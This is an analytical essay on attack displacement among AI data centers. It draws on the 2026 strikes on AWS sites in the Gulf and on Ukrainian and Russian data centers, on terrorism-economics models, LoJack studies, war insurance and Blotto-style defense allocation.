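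Displacement probably explains part of the Gulf's losses, and the evidence of the attacker's intent is better than in most terrorism cases. But Dönitz was unusually free to switch targets. He wanted to sink ships faster than the Allies could build them, so almost any merchant ship would do. Germany was already at war with the United States and had already built the U-boats. A wartime adversary attacking data centers to raise the patron's costs would be similarly free to switch, but a government trying to stop one training run in peacetime would not be.

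### Changing the method instead of the site

A missile battery at site A doesn't stop a hacker, a bribed employee or someone who cuts a cable. Mueller points out that each of these threats requires a different kind of hardening, and that protecting only some weak points may achieve little because the attacker can target the others.

If A is shielded from one kind of attack, the saboteur may change methods instead of moving to B. Suppose a drone attack costs 5. Its expected damage minus its cost is 0.8 × 10 − 5 = 3 at an unshielded A and 0.8 × 8 − 5 = 1.4 at B. A cyberattack costs only 1, but it succeeds half the time and does half as much damage, so the same calculation gives 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5 at A and 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 at B. Without a shield, the saboteur sends drones to A. If the patron shields A from drones, the saboteur's best remaining option is a cyberattack on A, and the expected damage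 falls from 8 to 2.5.

Suppose the patron also secures A's computers. The saboteur's best option becomes a drone attack on B, with expected damage of 6.4. The added protection more than doubles the patron's total loss, even though A is safer. The scores are close, and slightly different numbers would give another result. But blocking a cheap, less harmful method at one site can push the attacker toward a more destructive method at another.

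Gannon and colleagues' finding about Russia suggests that states change methods when they fear retaliation. Maass (2025) explains that methods short of open force appeal to states because they avoid international law's clearest red lines and make the defender worry that a military response would escalate the conflict. These methods also often achieve less than open force. Gannon and colleagues argue in Lawfare that Russia's use of them has often been ineffective.

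Attacks on power supplies or cables fall between a cyberattack and an air strike. They can stop a data center without destroying its chips, so work can resume once the operator restores the connection. But they can also affect people who have nothing to do with AI, because a power plant may serve a nearby city and a subsea cable may serve several countries. If A and B depend on the same cable, attacking it to stop A can also harm B.

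Covert methods also make displacement harder to detect. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which helps hide sabotage. If a rival responds to the shield by corrupting a training run, the developer may blame faulty software and start again. A patron that counts only drone and missile attacks would then conclude that its interceptors had deterred the rival.

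## What do the attacks on data centers in 2026 show?

Data centers were attacked in two wars in 2026. Iran hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf during its war with the United States and Israel. Russia and Ukraine began striking each other's data centers that autumn, more than four years into their war. These attacks provide little evidence about displacement, mainly because nobody is known to have defended one data center while leaving a similar one undefended.

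### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. Before sunrise on March 1, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region, as Kahn reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026).

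Iran's Fars news agency claimed that Iran had hit the Bahrain site deliberately, to find out what part such centers played in enemy military and intelligence work. The American military runs some of its work on AWS, but Kahn found no public evidence of whether the strikes affected that work. The RUSI analysts think Iran very probably meant to hit the UAE sites, though they doubt it knew whether the buildings had any military use. They suggest that Iran wanted to harm Gulf states and American companies, to disrupt or learn about military computing, and to unsettle ordinary life. Only the second aim depends much on which building the drones hit, because almost any large American data center in the region would have served the other two.

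AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", separate clusters of data centers that can take over from one another. The zones are within 100 km of each other, as Chan noted in *Iran's revenge* (2026). They are far enough apart that a fire or local power cut should affect only one, but a drone that can reach one zone can normally reach them all. In April, AWS's Bahrain region lost a second zone, which took the whole region offline.

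On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and gave no completion date. Customers in Bahrain would not get another update until early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

Iran claimed another attack after fighting resumed in July, despite a memorandum the two sides had signed in June to end the war. On July 21, Iran's Revolutionary Guard announced that it had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, in response to an American strike the day before on an unfinished nuclear plant at Darkhovin. Nobody had independently confirmed the claim when Exame's *Irã diz ter destruído o principal centro de dados da Amazon* (2026) appeared. The Guard called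 the site the "digital eye" of US Central Command, according to The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026).

If the claim is true, Iran fired cruise missiles at a cloud region that had been offline for three months, which would have disrupted very little computing. The attack could still have been worthwhile as a public reply to Darkhovin, or to make the site harder to rebuild, but a model that measures v by lost computing would not have predicted it.

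Iran has also threatened sites it is not known to have hit. On April 3, the Revolutionary Guard threatened the Stargate UAE campus, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026). In October, Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, warned that data cables and AI centers across the region could become targets if the war resumed. Gândul's *Iranul vrea să atace cablurile de internet subacvatice și centrele de date* reports that the Tasnim news agency published his warning with detailed maps of the cables.

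Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute thinks Tehran wants Gulf governments and American executives to fear for their investments and press Washington not to fight, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes*. If he is right, shielding one campus would weaken the threat only slightly, because Iran could target any other expensive American site in the Gulf.

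### Data centers in Ukraine and Russia

The table lists the main strikes that either side or the press reported from September to early December. For most of the Ukrainian sites, the last column gives the Russian defense ministry's claims, as reported by TASS, Fakti.bg and the Russian technology outlet CNews in *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026).

| 2026 | Attacker | Site | Claimed or known use |
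|---|---|---|---|
| September | Russia | De Novo, Kyiv | processing military intelligence |
| September | Russia | New-Telco | defense ministry internet traffic |
| September | Russia | United DC | foreign communications of the intelligence services |
| September 23 | Russia | MiroHost, Kyiv | commercial web hosting |
| Late September | Russia | Vodafone and Omega Telecom, Kyiv | internet access for the army |
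| Early October | Russia | UkrSibbank, Kyiv | storing and processing intelligence |
| October 8 | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo | cloud services and AI training |
| October 9 | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga | Yandex services |
| October | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir | Yandex services |
| Mid-October | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo | not yet in operation, by one account |
| November | Russia | MKM Telecom | military communications |
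| December 2 | Russia | regional data center, Dnipro | internet access for processing satellite images |

The damage to users varied widely. The strike on MiroHost destroyed its Kyiv data center but affected only about one customer in 20, because the company had reserved backup capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia (Stokel-Walker, *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів*). Russia is not known to have attacked these sites, which are all in NATO countries. In the model's terms, MiroHost lowered v in Kyiv by moving work to places where r, the extra risk of retaliation, is high.

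A fire stopped operations at Yandex's Sasovo data center, one of its five major sites, and a monitoring service logged 58,268 user complaints in a day. Yandex said its main consumer services kept working. The next day's attack on Kaluga completely disabled several modules, according to The Free Press Journal. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reported the attack on Vladimir. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia* cites Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, who noted that two of the three sites were still offline and that sanctions would make the equipment hard to replace.

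Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, reported no disruption. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations says the bank's data center is still under construction, which would explain why.

The October campaign probably went beyond these four sites. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* also lists facilities linked to the social media company VK and the Federal Tax Service. By November, Russian companies were looking for backup capacity in Kazakhstan and Belarus, and some had started moving work there.

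### Did Iran choose the less defended countries?

Iran launched far more drones and missiles at its Arab neighbors than at Israel, which had attacked it and is heavily defended. At first sight, this looks like large-scale displacement. The launch figures below come from a tracker that Jalal describes in *DATA* and cover February 28 to April 7. The interception rates come from Asianet Newsable and cover only the early part of the war. A dash means there is no usable figure.

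| Target | Launches | Share of total | Drones among launches | Interception rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 2,767 | 35% | 80% | 93% |
| Israel | about 1,360 | 17% | 56% | – |
| Kuwait | 1,168 | 15% | 69% | – |
| Saudi Arabia | 931 | 12% | 91% | – |
| Bahrain | 665 | 8% | 72% | 76% |
| Iraq | 340 | 4% | – | – |
| Qatar | 316 | 4% | 35% | 89% |

Israel's share is also 17 to 20% in other counts, including those in Al Majalla's *UAE bears the brunt of Iran attacks in the Gulf*. Within the Gulf, though, the pattern is the opposite of what displacement would produce. The UAE reported the highest interception rate of the three countries with figures, yet Iran fired more than four times as much at it as at Bahrain, which reported the lowest.

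These rates are rough. As of March 3, Bahrain had published how many missiles and drones it had destroyed, but not how many had been launched (Reuters figures in Al-Monitor, 2026). CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* adds "if true" when it cites Gulf claims of 80 to 90%. Even accurate rates would not measure how well any one data center is protected. By March 3, the UAE had intercepted 755 of 812 drones, but the other 57 came down on its territory, and some hit Amazon's buildings. If each drone has a 7% chance of getting through, an attacker that aims 14 at one site has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, and an attacker that aims 30 has an 89% chance.

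Changes in Iran's targeting after it saw how well each country defended itself are a better check, and they only partly fit displacement. The UAE and Qatar published comparable counts on March 3 and March 9, the later ones reported by Kiprinform. The UAE received 65% of the ballistic missiles fired at the two countries up to March 3 and 72% over the next six days. This fits displacement, since Qatar had been stopping a slightly larger share of the missiles fired at it (97%, against 92% in the UAE). But the UAE's share of drones also rose slightly, from 95% to 96%. Displacement would have lowered it, because Qatar had stopped only 62% of the drones fired at it, against 93% in the UAE.

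Iran also kept firing at the UAE after the UAE had demonstrated what its defenses could do. The UAE detected 137 ballistic missiles on the first day of the war. From the third day until March 17, it detected about nine a day, with no clear downward trend, according to Janes, a defense publication. Iran's total launches fell quickly after the first four days, so the early drop in the UAE is not evidence that good defenses diverted attacks elsewhere.

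Several other differences between the countries could explain where the launches went:

- **Distance and weapons.** Israel is much farther from Iran than the Gulf states are, and a short-range missile that can't reach Israel was never available to be diverted from it. In early figures that The New Arab's *Iran 'targeted Gulf with more missiles and drones than Israel'* could not verify, Iran fired two missiles for every drone at Israel, but four drones for every missile at the Gulf states.
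- **American bases.** The Gulf states host American forces, which Iran wanted to hit for their own sake. The patron also tends to put interceptors where it expects attacks, so good defenses and heavy fire can go together even if defenses do push some attacks away.
- **Politics.** Iran hoped that Gulf governments under fire would press Washington to end the war, according to AGSI, an institute that studies the Gulf. Attacking Israel could not have done this. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment adds in The Express Tribune that technology companies are a symbol of cooperation between the Gulf and the United States.

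All of these counts also cover every kind of target, from airports to oil terminals. For data centers alone, the closest comparison is among AWS's three Middle East regions, in the UAE, Bahrain and Israel. Amazon reported damage in the first two but not the third. Iran may have avoided the Israeli region because of Israel's defenses, tried to hit it and failed, or preferred targets in the Gulf for reasons unrelated to air defenses. Without a change in defenses that would allow a before-and-after comparison, these explanations fit the facts about equally well.

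### Retaliation and a longer target list

Ukraine gave a different reason for its strikes. After the Sasovo attack, President Volodymyr Zelensky stopped short of claiming responsibility, but said that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centers and that Ukraine responds "in mirror-like fashion". If the October strikes were retaliation, they would have happened whatever Russia had done to protect its other targets, and so would not count as displacement.

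The stated reasons for these attacks deserve some suspicion, though. Kubo Mačák, a law-of-war expert quoted by UA.News, explains that a data center is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military operations and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. Russia's defense ministry therefore had good reason to describe the sites it hit as military whether or not they were. Zelensky also had a domestic audience that wanted Russia punished.

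Displacement could instead have happened from one type of target to another. Over the year, both sides extended their drone attacks from energy facilities and refineries to ports, ships, warehouses and finally data centers. Perhaps the refineries had become too well defended, so both sides sent drones to less defended targets.

If that were the main reason, attacks on the older targets should have fallen. Those attacks continued. When Russia announced the strike on MKM Telecom in November, it also claimed hits on a refinery, two electrical substations and a locomotive, according to Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine*. TASS's *IN BRIEF* summarizes the December 2 announcement, which listed the Dnipro data center alongside a gas facility, two logistics hubs, another locomotive and a cargo ship. Russia seems to have had enough drones to add data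 centers to its targets without giving up refineries. But two lists of claimed hits can't rule out a decline, since neither records how many drones Russia sent at each type of target.

Retaliation explains why and when Ukraine struck data centers, but not how it chose which ones to hit. The six Russian regions that TechRadar lists for October don't include Moscow, which has many data centers and is probably the best-defended city in Russia. Distance can't be the reason, because Vladimir is farther from Ukraine than Moscow. Ukraine may have chosen targets outside Moscow because of the city's air defenses, which would be displacement between sites, or because Yandex's large campuses elsewhere were better targets anyway. It may also have tried and failed to hit sites in Moscow.

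Russia's choice of targets is evidence against displacement. Kyiv is the Ukrainian city most likely to have strong air defenses, yet Russia's ministry claimed to have hit at least four data centers there in September and early October, before Russia hit the one in Dnipro. The most valuable targets may have been in Kyiv.

At Sasovo, even the intended target is uncertain. The data center stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defense industry and is under British sanctions. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* says the drones may have been meant for the plant, the data center or both. Martin treats all three Yandex strikes as retaliation, and two more attacks on Yandex within days make it unlikely that the data center was hit by accident. But a researcher counting attacks one at a time would still have to decide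 how to record this one.

### Cloud services more than AI training

Most of the sites that Iran, Russia and Ukraine hit ran general cloud, hosting or telecommunications services. None is known to have been training a leading AI model. Sasovo comes closest, since it housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to develop AI. Those machines were built around Nvidia's A100 chips, which were already several years old but which Russia would struggle to replace.

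Kaluga is also much smaller than frontier data centers. It is a 63 MW site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*, and the computers at Colossus 2 draw about twenty times as much. Martin expects the strikes to set Russian AI back further but to have minimal effect on the global race.

The attackers of 2026 seem to have wanted to hurt an economy, an army or an alliance, which they could also have done by attacking many other sites. No publicly known attack that year was meant to stop a particular training run, so the case in which an attacker is least free to switch targets remains untested. The closest test would have been an attack on Stargate UAE, whose designers are now considering whether to disperse it.

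### What a real test would need

To detect displacement between data centers, a study would need a date on which one group of sites became better defended, a similar group within the attacker's reach that stayed undefended, and counts of attacks on both groups before and after that date. The counts should include failed attacks, because otherwise a shield that stops every drone would look the same as one that nobody attacks. They should also include cyberattacks and cut cables, for the reasons given in the previous section.

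Two groups aren't enough if the war itself is changing. Suppose a researcher also counts attacks on a third group, which is exposed to the same war but which the attacker can reach only with other weapons. Drones kept away from the shielded sites can't turn up there. With invented numbers:

| Attacks per month | Before the shield | After the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Newly shielded sites | 6 | 3 |
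| Undefended sites within reach | 4 | 8 |
| Sites reachable only with other weapons | 4 | 6 |

In a simple before-and-after comparison, the shielded sites had three fewer attacks and the undefended sites had four more, a displacement rate of 133%. But attacks on the third group rose by half, which suggests that the whole war intensified. If so, without the shield, the shielded sites would have had nine attacks and the undefended sites six. The shield therefore prevented six attacks at the shielded sites and added two at the undefended ones, a displacement rate of 33%.

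Even that estimate would be unreliable. When a researcher expects six attacks a month, chance alone often moves the count by two or three, so eight is not unusual. If attacks occur independently, a rise of one third reaches two standard deviations only when the expected count is about 36. Each war of 2026 has had well under 36 known attacks on data centers.

During the war in the Gulf, at least one host country's defenses changed at a known time. Janes reported that in March Britain sent Kuwait Rapid Sentry, a short-range air defense system used mainly against drones. The UAE faced more ballistic missiles at the end of that month, between 8 and 20 a day, but this is not evidence of displacement, because a system that shoots down drones in Kuwait gives Iran no reason to move ballistic missiles to the UAE. Britain also presumably sent the system because Iran was already attacking Kuwait heavily,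 so, as with Israel's barrier, some of any later fall in attacks might have happened anyway.

Russia may provide a better opportunity to observe displacement. On October 21, its digital ministry issued guidance on protecting data centers with nets, jamming equipment and camouflage, according to TechRadar's *Russland ønsker å kamuflere datasentre for å beskytte dem mot bombing*. The guidance classifies sites as strategic (K1), economic (K2) or corporate (K3), and K1 sites will probably get the most protection. If operators follow it, some Russian data centers will soon be much harder to hit than others within range of the same drones.

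Comparing all K1 sites with all K3 sites would be misleading, because Ukraine presumably wants to hit the strategic sites more. It would be better to compare sites that barely qualified for K1 with sites that barely missed it, using the date each site's nets went up rather than the date of the guidance. Russia is unlikely to publish the list or the dates, but satellite images might show the nets.

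## Who bears the risk when an attack moves to another country?

Suppose sites A and B are in different countries and attacks are cheap (k = 3). When the patron shields A, A's host avoids an expected loss of 8, but the attack moves to B, and B's host faces an expected loss of 6.4. Economists call this loss an external cost because B's host had no say in the decision.

A patron that ignores B sees the full gain of 8. If the interceptors cost the equivalent of 4, the patron will think the benefit is twice the cost, although it has paid 4 to save its two allies 1.6.

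In practice the United States would find it hard to ignore B, because Americans own property there. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, notes that American interests suffered a large share of transnational terrorist attacks even in years when none took place on American soil. In 2000 they suffered 200 of the 426 attacks. An American-owned data center in B would be exposed in the same way.

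### When every host defends itself

Suppose there is no patron, and each host can buy a shield for 3. A's host pays 3 to avoid losing 8, and the attack moves to B. B's host pays 3 to avoid losing 6.4, and the attack moves to C, whose host pays 3 to avoid losing 4. No site is now worth attacking, because A scores zero and the others score less. Each purchase made sense for the host that made it, but together the hosts spent 9 to remove an expected loss of 8. They would have done slightly better to buy nothing and share A's loss.

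If each shield cost 2, the same race would be worthwhile, since the hosts would spend 6 to save 8. Whether the race wastes money therefore depends on what shields cost and on whether the attacker gives up once every site has one.

Sandler reduces the problem to two countries, A and B, that face the same terrorists. In his example, a country that strengthens its defenses gains 6 but imposes a cost of 4 on each country. The defender's cost covers the defenses and the greater risk to its citizens abroad, while the other country's cost is the damage from diverted attacks. Sandler compares this with action against the terrorists, such as destroying their bases, which gives each country a benefit of 4 at a cost of 6 to the country that acts. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

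| Who acts | Defensive measures | Action against the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A | 2, −4 | −2, 4 |
| Only B | −4, 2 | 4, −2 |
| Both | −2, −2 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A is better off defending. If B has no new defenses, A gets 2 instead of 0, and if B has them, A gets −2 instead of −4. B faces the same choice, so both defend and each gets −2, although each would have gotten 0 if neither had defended. With action against the attacker, each country instead prefers to let the other act, so neither does, and both forgo a payoff of 2.

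The numbers are invented, but the pattern also appears in more general models. Arce and Sandler (2005), in *Counterterrorism*, find that governments that can choose either policy, or both, tend to favor defense and get worse joint results than if they had gone after the terrorists. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2009), in *The Interplay between Preemptive and Defensive Counterterrorism Measures*, conclude that the country most likely to act against the attacker is one for which defense is expensive and which has more at stake abroad. The United States fits that description.

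These models fit the Gulf less well. In Sandler's game, one country's action against the attacker can only help the other country. But Iranian drones hit Amazon's buildings in the UAE the morning after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. When the attacker is a state that can retaliate against its enemies' allies within range, attacking it can also harm the countries that host data centers, possibly more than a neighbor's defenses would.

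Sharing intelligence can also make the race worse. If the patron tells its allies which site an adversary prefers but leaves each to arrange its own defense, the likely target knows when to spend money on diverting the attack. Sandler shows that this kind of partial cooperation can leave countries worse off than no cooperation.

### When hosts defend too little

With k = 7, a shield at A prevents the attack altogether, which avoids a loss of 8 without harming B. But if an American company owns the data center and most of its users live elsewhere, A's host country might bear only 2 of that loss. It would then refuse to pay 3 for a shield that is worth 8 to everyone combined.

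Greece had a similar problem with 17 November, a terrorist group that attacked American, NATO and other foreign targets there. According to Sandler, the group carried out 146 attacks and murdered 22 people before the first arrests in 2002, which followed an accidental explosion rather than good police work. He attributes Greece's weak response to the victims being mostly foreign.

According to Sandler and Siqueira's *Global terrorism* (2006), a country defends too much when only its interests at home are at risk, and too little when the threat is global. Data centers in the Gulf fall between these two cases. The strikes on Amazon interrupted local banking and payments, so the host countries had plenty to lose. Soliman explains that Gulf governments also put up the capital for many of the region's AI projects to attract American companies. This moves more of the potential loss to the host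 and gives it a stronger reason to pay for defense.

### What car thieves could and could not see

LoJack is a radio transmitter the size of a deck of cards, hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. Nothing on the outside of the car shows it is there, so a thief can't avoid cars that have one.

*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) estimates that every three LoJack devices in central cities prevented about one car theft a year. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles after LoJack went on sale, though those totals include the effects of anything else that was changing crime there. People who bought LoJack received less than a tenth of its benefit. Most of the rest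 went to other car owners, because thieves were stealing fewer cars of every kind. Other crimes didn't noticeably increase.

Ford installed LoJack, a device for tracking stolen cars, in certain new models in four Mexican states. Its dealers advertised this, so it was widely known which cars had the device. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) found that thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 a year. But thieves stole about 22 more cars a year in states outside the program, a displacement rate of 18%. The extra thefts were of the same Ford models, probably because thieves wanted them for parts, and there was no clear increase in thefts of other models. The theory of close substitutes predicts this pattern, since a thief with a buyer for Windstar parts needs another Windstar.

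The estimate of 18% is less certain than it appears. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), an early draft of the same study, found that nearly all the prevented thefts had moved to nearby states. That draft used a slightly longer run of data, more car models and a different statistical method. The published figure should replace the draft's, but a study of a few dozen attacks on data centers would be at least as sensitive to such choices.

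LoJack also leads the police to thieves and to the workshops that strip stolen cars, 53 of them in Los Angeles alone by NBER's count. Catching thieves protects every car nearby, whether or not the device is hidden. An air defense battery doesn't catch attackers, so concealing its interceptors would probably help B less than the American results suggest.

Even so, the two studies show why hosts acting alone may choose the wrong kind of protection. When attacks take few resources, A's host does best with visible protection, which diverts the attack to B, even though secret protection would reduce the two countries' combined losses more.

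Gonzalez-Navarro suggests that a higher level of government should handle crimes that move easily across state lines, because it would count the losses in both states. Countries have no government above them, and the nearest equivalent is a shared patron, but only if it counts B's losses.

### What war insurance cost in the Gulf

A greater risk of attack can hurt a host or owner even if no attack comes, because insurers charge for the risk. Before the war with Iran, $100 million of cover against war and terrorism in the Gulf cost about $250,000 a year. By early April 2026 it cost $5 million, Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon said in an interview for *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026).

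Other estimates vary, partly because they cover different properties and dates. In Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover*, an S&P analyst put the cost of insuring Gulf real estate at 6 to 8% of a property's value, compared with well under 1% in peacetime. Insurance Business' *Howden Re analysis points to aggregation risk from multi-country strikes* reports price increases of four to six times or more, with some quotes as high as 10%. It also reports more than 500 requests for new policies, with demand rising particularly for Western-operated sites.

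For data centers, the shortage of cover may matter more than its price. A developer could once insure a single site for up to $3 billion. Peiser thought he could probably arrange at most $100 million in April. That is less than 0.3% of the $38 billion cost of a gigawatt data center in Epoch AI's model. The owners and their investors, including Gulf governments, would bear nearly all of the rest.

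Insurers bore some of the loss under existing policies. Peiser estimates that they had about $50 billion of war cover in force across the Middle East, at prices set before the fighting. But ordinary commercial policies exclude war, and many Gulf businesses had dropped the extra cover to save money. The owner of Dubai's Fairmont the Palm hotel, for example, had insured it against terrorism and sabotage but not war, according to people who spoke to the Hindustan Times.

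Governments can also take on part of the risk. *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles* (Recamara, 2026) describes a $40 billion American reinsurance facility for shipping, backed by Chubb, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway. Premiums for the Strait of Hormuz stayed near record highs anyway.

None of these figures shows displacement, because they don't compare defended sites with undefended ones. Insurance prices could in principle help measure it, since quotes can change within weeks. *Saudi Oil Export Strategy Hits New Hurdle* (Saul, 2026) reports that the price of insuring a tanker loaded at Saudi Arabia's main Red Sea port tripled in a short time that September. If a shield at A raised the price of cover at B from 1% to 2% of the insured value, B's operator would pay another $1 million a year for every $100 million insured. But quotes reflect insurers'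 fears and how much money they have, so a rise at B would be evidence of what insurers expect, which may differ from what the adversary intends.

### What an exposed host can do

B's host can buy its own defenses, and the wealthier Gulf states probably will, but a poorer host may not be able to afford them. Soliman cites figures through May 6 showing that about 93% of Iran's ballistic missiles and 95% of its drones did not hit anything. He thinks these rates make defending data centers feasible, and he wants builders to budget for security from the start so that no one assumes somebody else will pay. Even if B's host defends itself, the attack may move on to C.

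A guarantee from the patron costs B's host less. In the model, the attacker prefers C if a promise to retaliate adds more than 2.4 to the expected cost of striking B. The promise has to come from a government. Martin writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that customers may ask cloud companies to assure them the disruption won't happen again, but that no company can reasonably do so. Soliman suggests either an agreement with the United States or a collective arrangement among the Gulf states. The advantage of a collective arrangement is that its members would have to consider each other's losses.

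B's host could also ask for payment. Since A's host gains 8 and B's loses 6.4, any payment between those amounts leaves both better off, before the cost of the shield. If the shield costs more than 1.6, no payment can cover B's host's loss and still leave A's host and the patron ahead. Requiring payment is therefore a useful test of whether the shield saves the two hosts together more than it costs. But B's host would have difficulty proving that the attack would otherwise have gone to A, and it might neglect its own defenses if it expected compensation.

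Or it could refuse the data center. If hosting is worth 2 to B's host and a strike would cause it an expected loss of 6.4, the host can expect to lose more than it gains once the chance that the adversary attacks exceeds about 31%. Gulf governments still seem to think hosting is worthwhile. In May, the UAE's ambassador in Washington said his country was "doubling down" on American technology, and Brookfield, an investment company, confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar would go ahead, according to Soliman.

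Neutrality might protect a host whose alliance is the reason for the attack, and voters may favor something like it. *Terrorist backlash, terrorism mitigation, and policy delegation* (Siqueira and Sandler, 2007) models voters who elect governments that do little about terrorists, because they fear reprisals and hope other countries will deal with the problem. But neutrality won't help much if the adversary chooses targets by who owns them. Hoffman reports that at the end of March, Iran's Revolutionary Guard warned that it would treat the Middle East facilities of 18 American companies, including Microsoft and Google, as "legitimate targets".

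### Does the patron owe the exposed host anything?

One can argue that the defender owes nothing. The adversary chose to attack B and is responsible for the damage. People don't normally owe their neighbors compensation for fitting a better lock, even if a burglar then goes next door. B's host also accepted the data center and earns money from it. Before the shield went up, B was safe only because A was the more attractive target, and B's host has no right to insist that A stay undefended for its benefit.

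These arguments work well for A's host, which was protecting itself. They are weaker for the patron, because it is allied with both countries and chose which to protect. A city that moves its police from one district to another is accountable to the residents of both, even though it doesn't commit the burglaries. The patron also knew, or could have worked out, where the attack was likely to move.

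How much the patron owes should therefore depend on what it did to put B at risk. If the patron encouraged B's host to build a data center for American companies, and then sent the available interceptors to A, B's host has a strong claim to some help. The claim is weaker if B's host turned down an offer of defense, or sought the data center against the patron's advice. A country with no alliance and no American data center has hardly any claim to more than a warning.

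The patron could pay part of the war-risk premium at B from the day the interceptors arrive at A. If help came only after an attack, the two governments would argue over whether the interceptors had caused it, and someone would have to prove where the drones would otherwise have gone.

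## Should a patron defend every site or only a few?

A patron that counts every ally's losses still has to decide where to put its interceptors. In *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, Powell (2009) analyzes a defender who divides limited resources among several sites before an attacker chooses which one to strike. He finds that the defender should minimize what the attacker can expect to gain from its best target. If the patron and the attacker value the sites alike, this means the patron should minimize its largest expected loss from a strike on any one site.

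Sites A, B and C are again worth 10, 8 and 5, and an attack on any of them has a 0.8 chance of success. In this example, the patron can lower these probabilities by a total of 0.5, divided however it likes. If it applies the whole reduction to A, the expected damage from an attack there falls to 3, but an attack on B still does 6.4. If it takes about 0.31 off A and 0.19 off B, the expected damage is about 4.9 at either site and 4 at C, which has no defenses. Splitting the reduction therefore lowers the worst expected loss from 6.4 to about 4.9.

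With k = 5, if the patron spends its whole budget on A, B scores 1.4 and the attack moves there. If the patron splits the budget instead, A and B both score about −0.1 and C scores −1, so the attacker attacks nothing.

Under this rule, the patron first defends the site that most attracts the attacker until the second site is equally attractive, then defends both until the third is too. In the example, the first 0.16 of success probability removed comes from A alone and the next 0.54 from A and B together, so C gets no defense until the total reaches 0.7. Each further reduction also helps less as more sites are involved. Removing 0.1 lowers the worst loss by 1.0 while only A needs defending, by 0.44 once B does too, and by 0.24 once all three do.

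Military planners have not always worked this way. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005), in *A Two-Sided Optimization for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense*, describe a US Navy planning system that positioned interceptors for the highest-priority target until the chance of stopping a missile was high enough, then moved to the next. That resembles spending the whole 0.5 on A. None of the three planning systems they reviewed accounted for how an enemy would respond to the defenses it saw. Their own program, JOINT DEFENDER, places Patriot batteries, THAAD batteries and Aegis warships to minimize the damage from the worst attack the enemy could make in response. It solved a realistic North Korean scenario in a few minutes on a laptop.

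### How many sites are enough?

The number of sites the patron must defend depends on k. The table shows how much the patron must lower an attack's probability of success at each site to bring every score to zero. Slightly larger reductions deter the attack.

| Cost of attacking (k) | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.48 |
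| 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.55 |

A light shield at one site is enough against an adversary with a lot to lose. If the adversary loses little by attacking, the patron has to defend all three sites, which costs at least eleven times as much.

Powell's rule still works if the patron and the attacker value the sites differently. In an earlier variant of the example, B was worth 12 to the patron but only 8 to the attacker, so shielding A alone did more harm than good. With the split budget, the attacker has no preference between A and B. The patron can then shift a little protection to B, so that the attacker strikes A and the loss is limited to about 4.9. Powell shows that, in general, an attacker with several equally good targets ends up striking the one where the defender loses least.

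*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) considers defenses that protect every site at once, such as border security, intelligence and operations against the attackers. For data centers, the equivalent might be early-warning sensors shared by several allies, or intelligence work that exposes a ring of saboteurs. If the patron is defending two sites, such a measure is the better use of money when it reduces an attack's chance of success at each site by more than half as much as spending the same amount on one site would reduce it there. With ten sites, the threshold falls to a tenth. A patron with many sites to defend should therefore spend more of its budget on measures that cover all of them.

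### When the patron doesn't know what the attacker wants

The rule requires the patron to know how the attacker ranks the sites. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson drop this assumption in *Choosing What to Protect* (2007). In their model, the attacker sees the defenses before choosing a target, but the defender can only assign probabilities to how much the attacker values each site.

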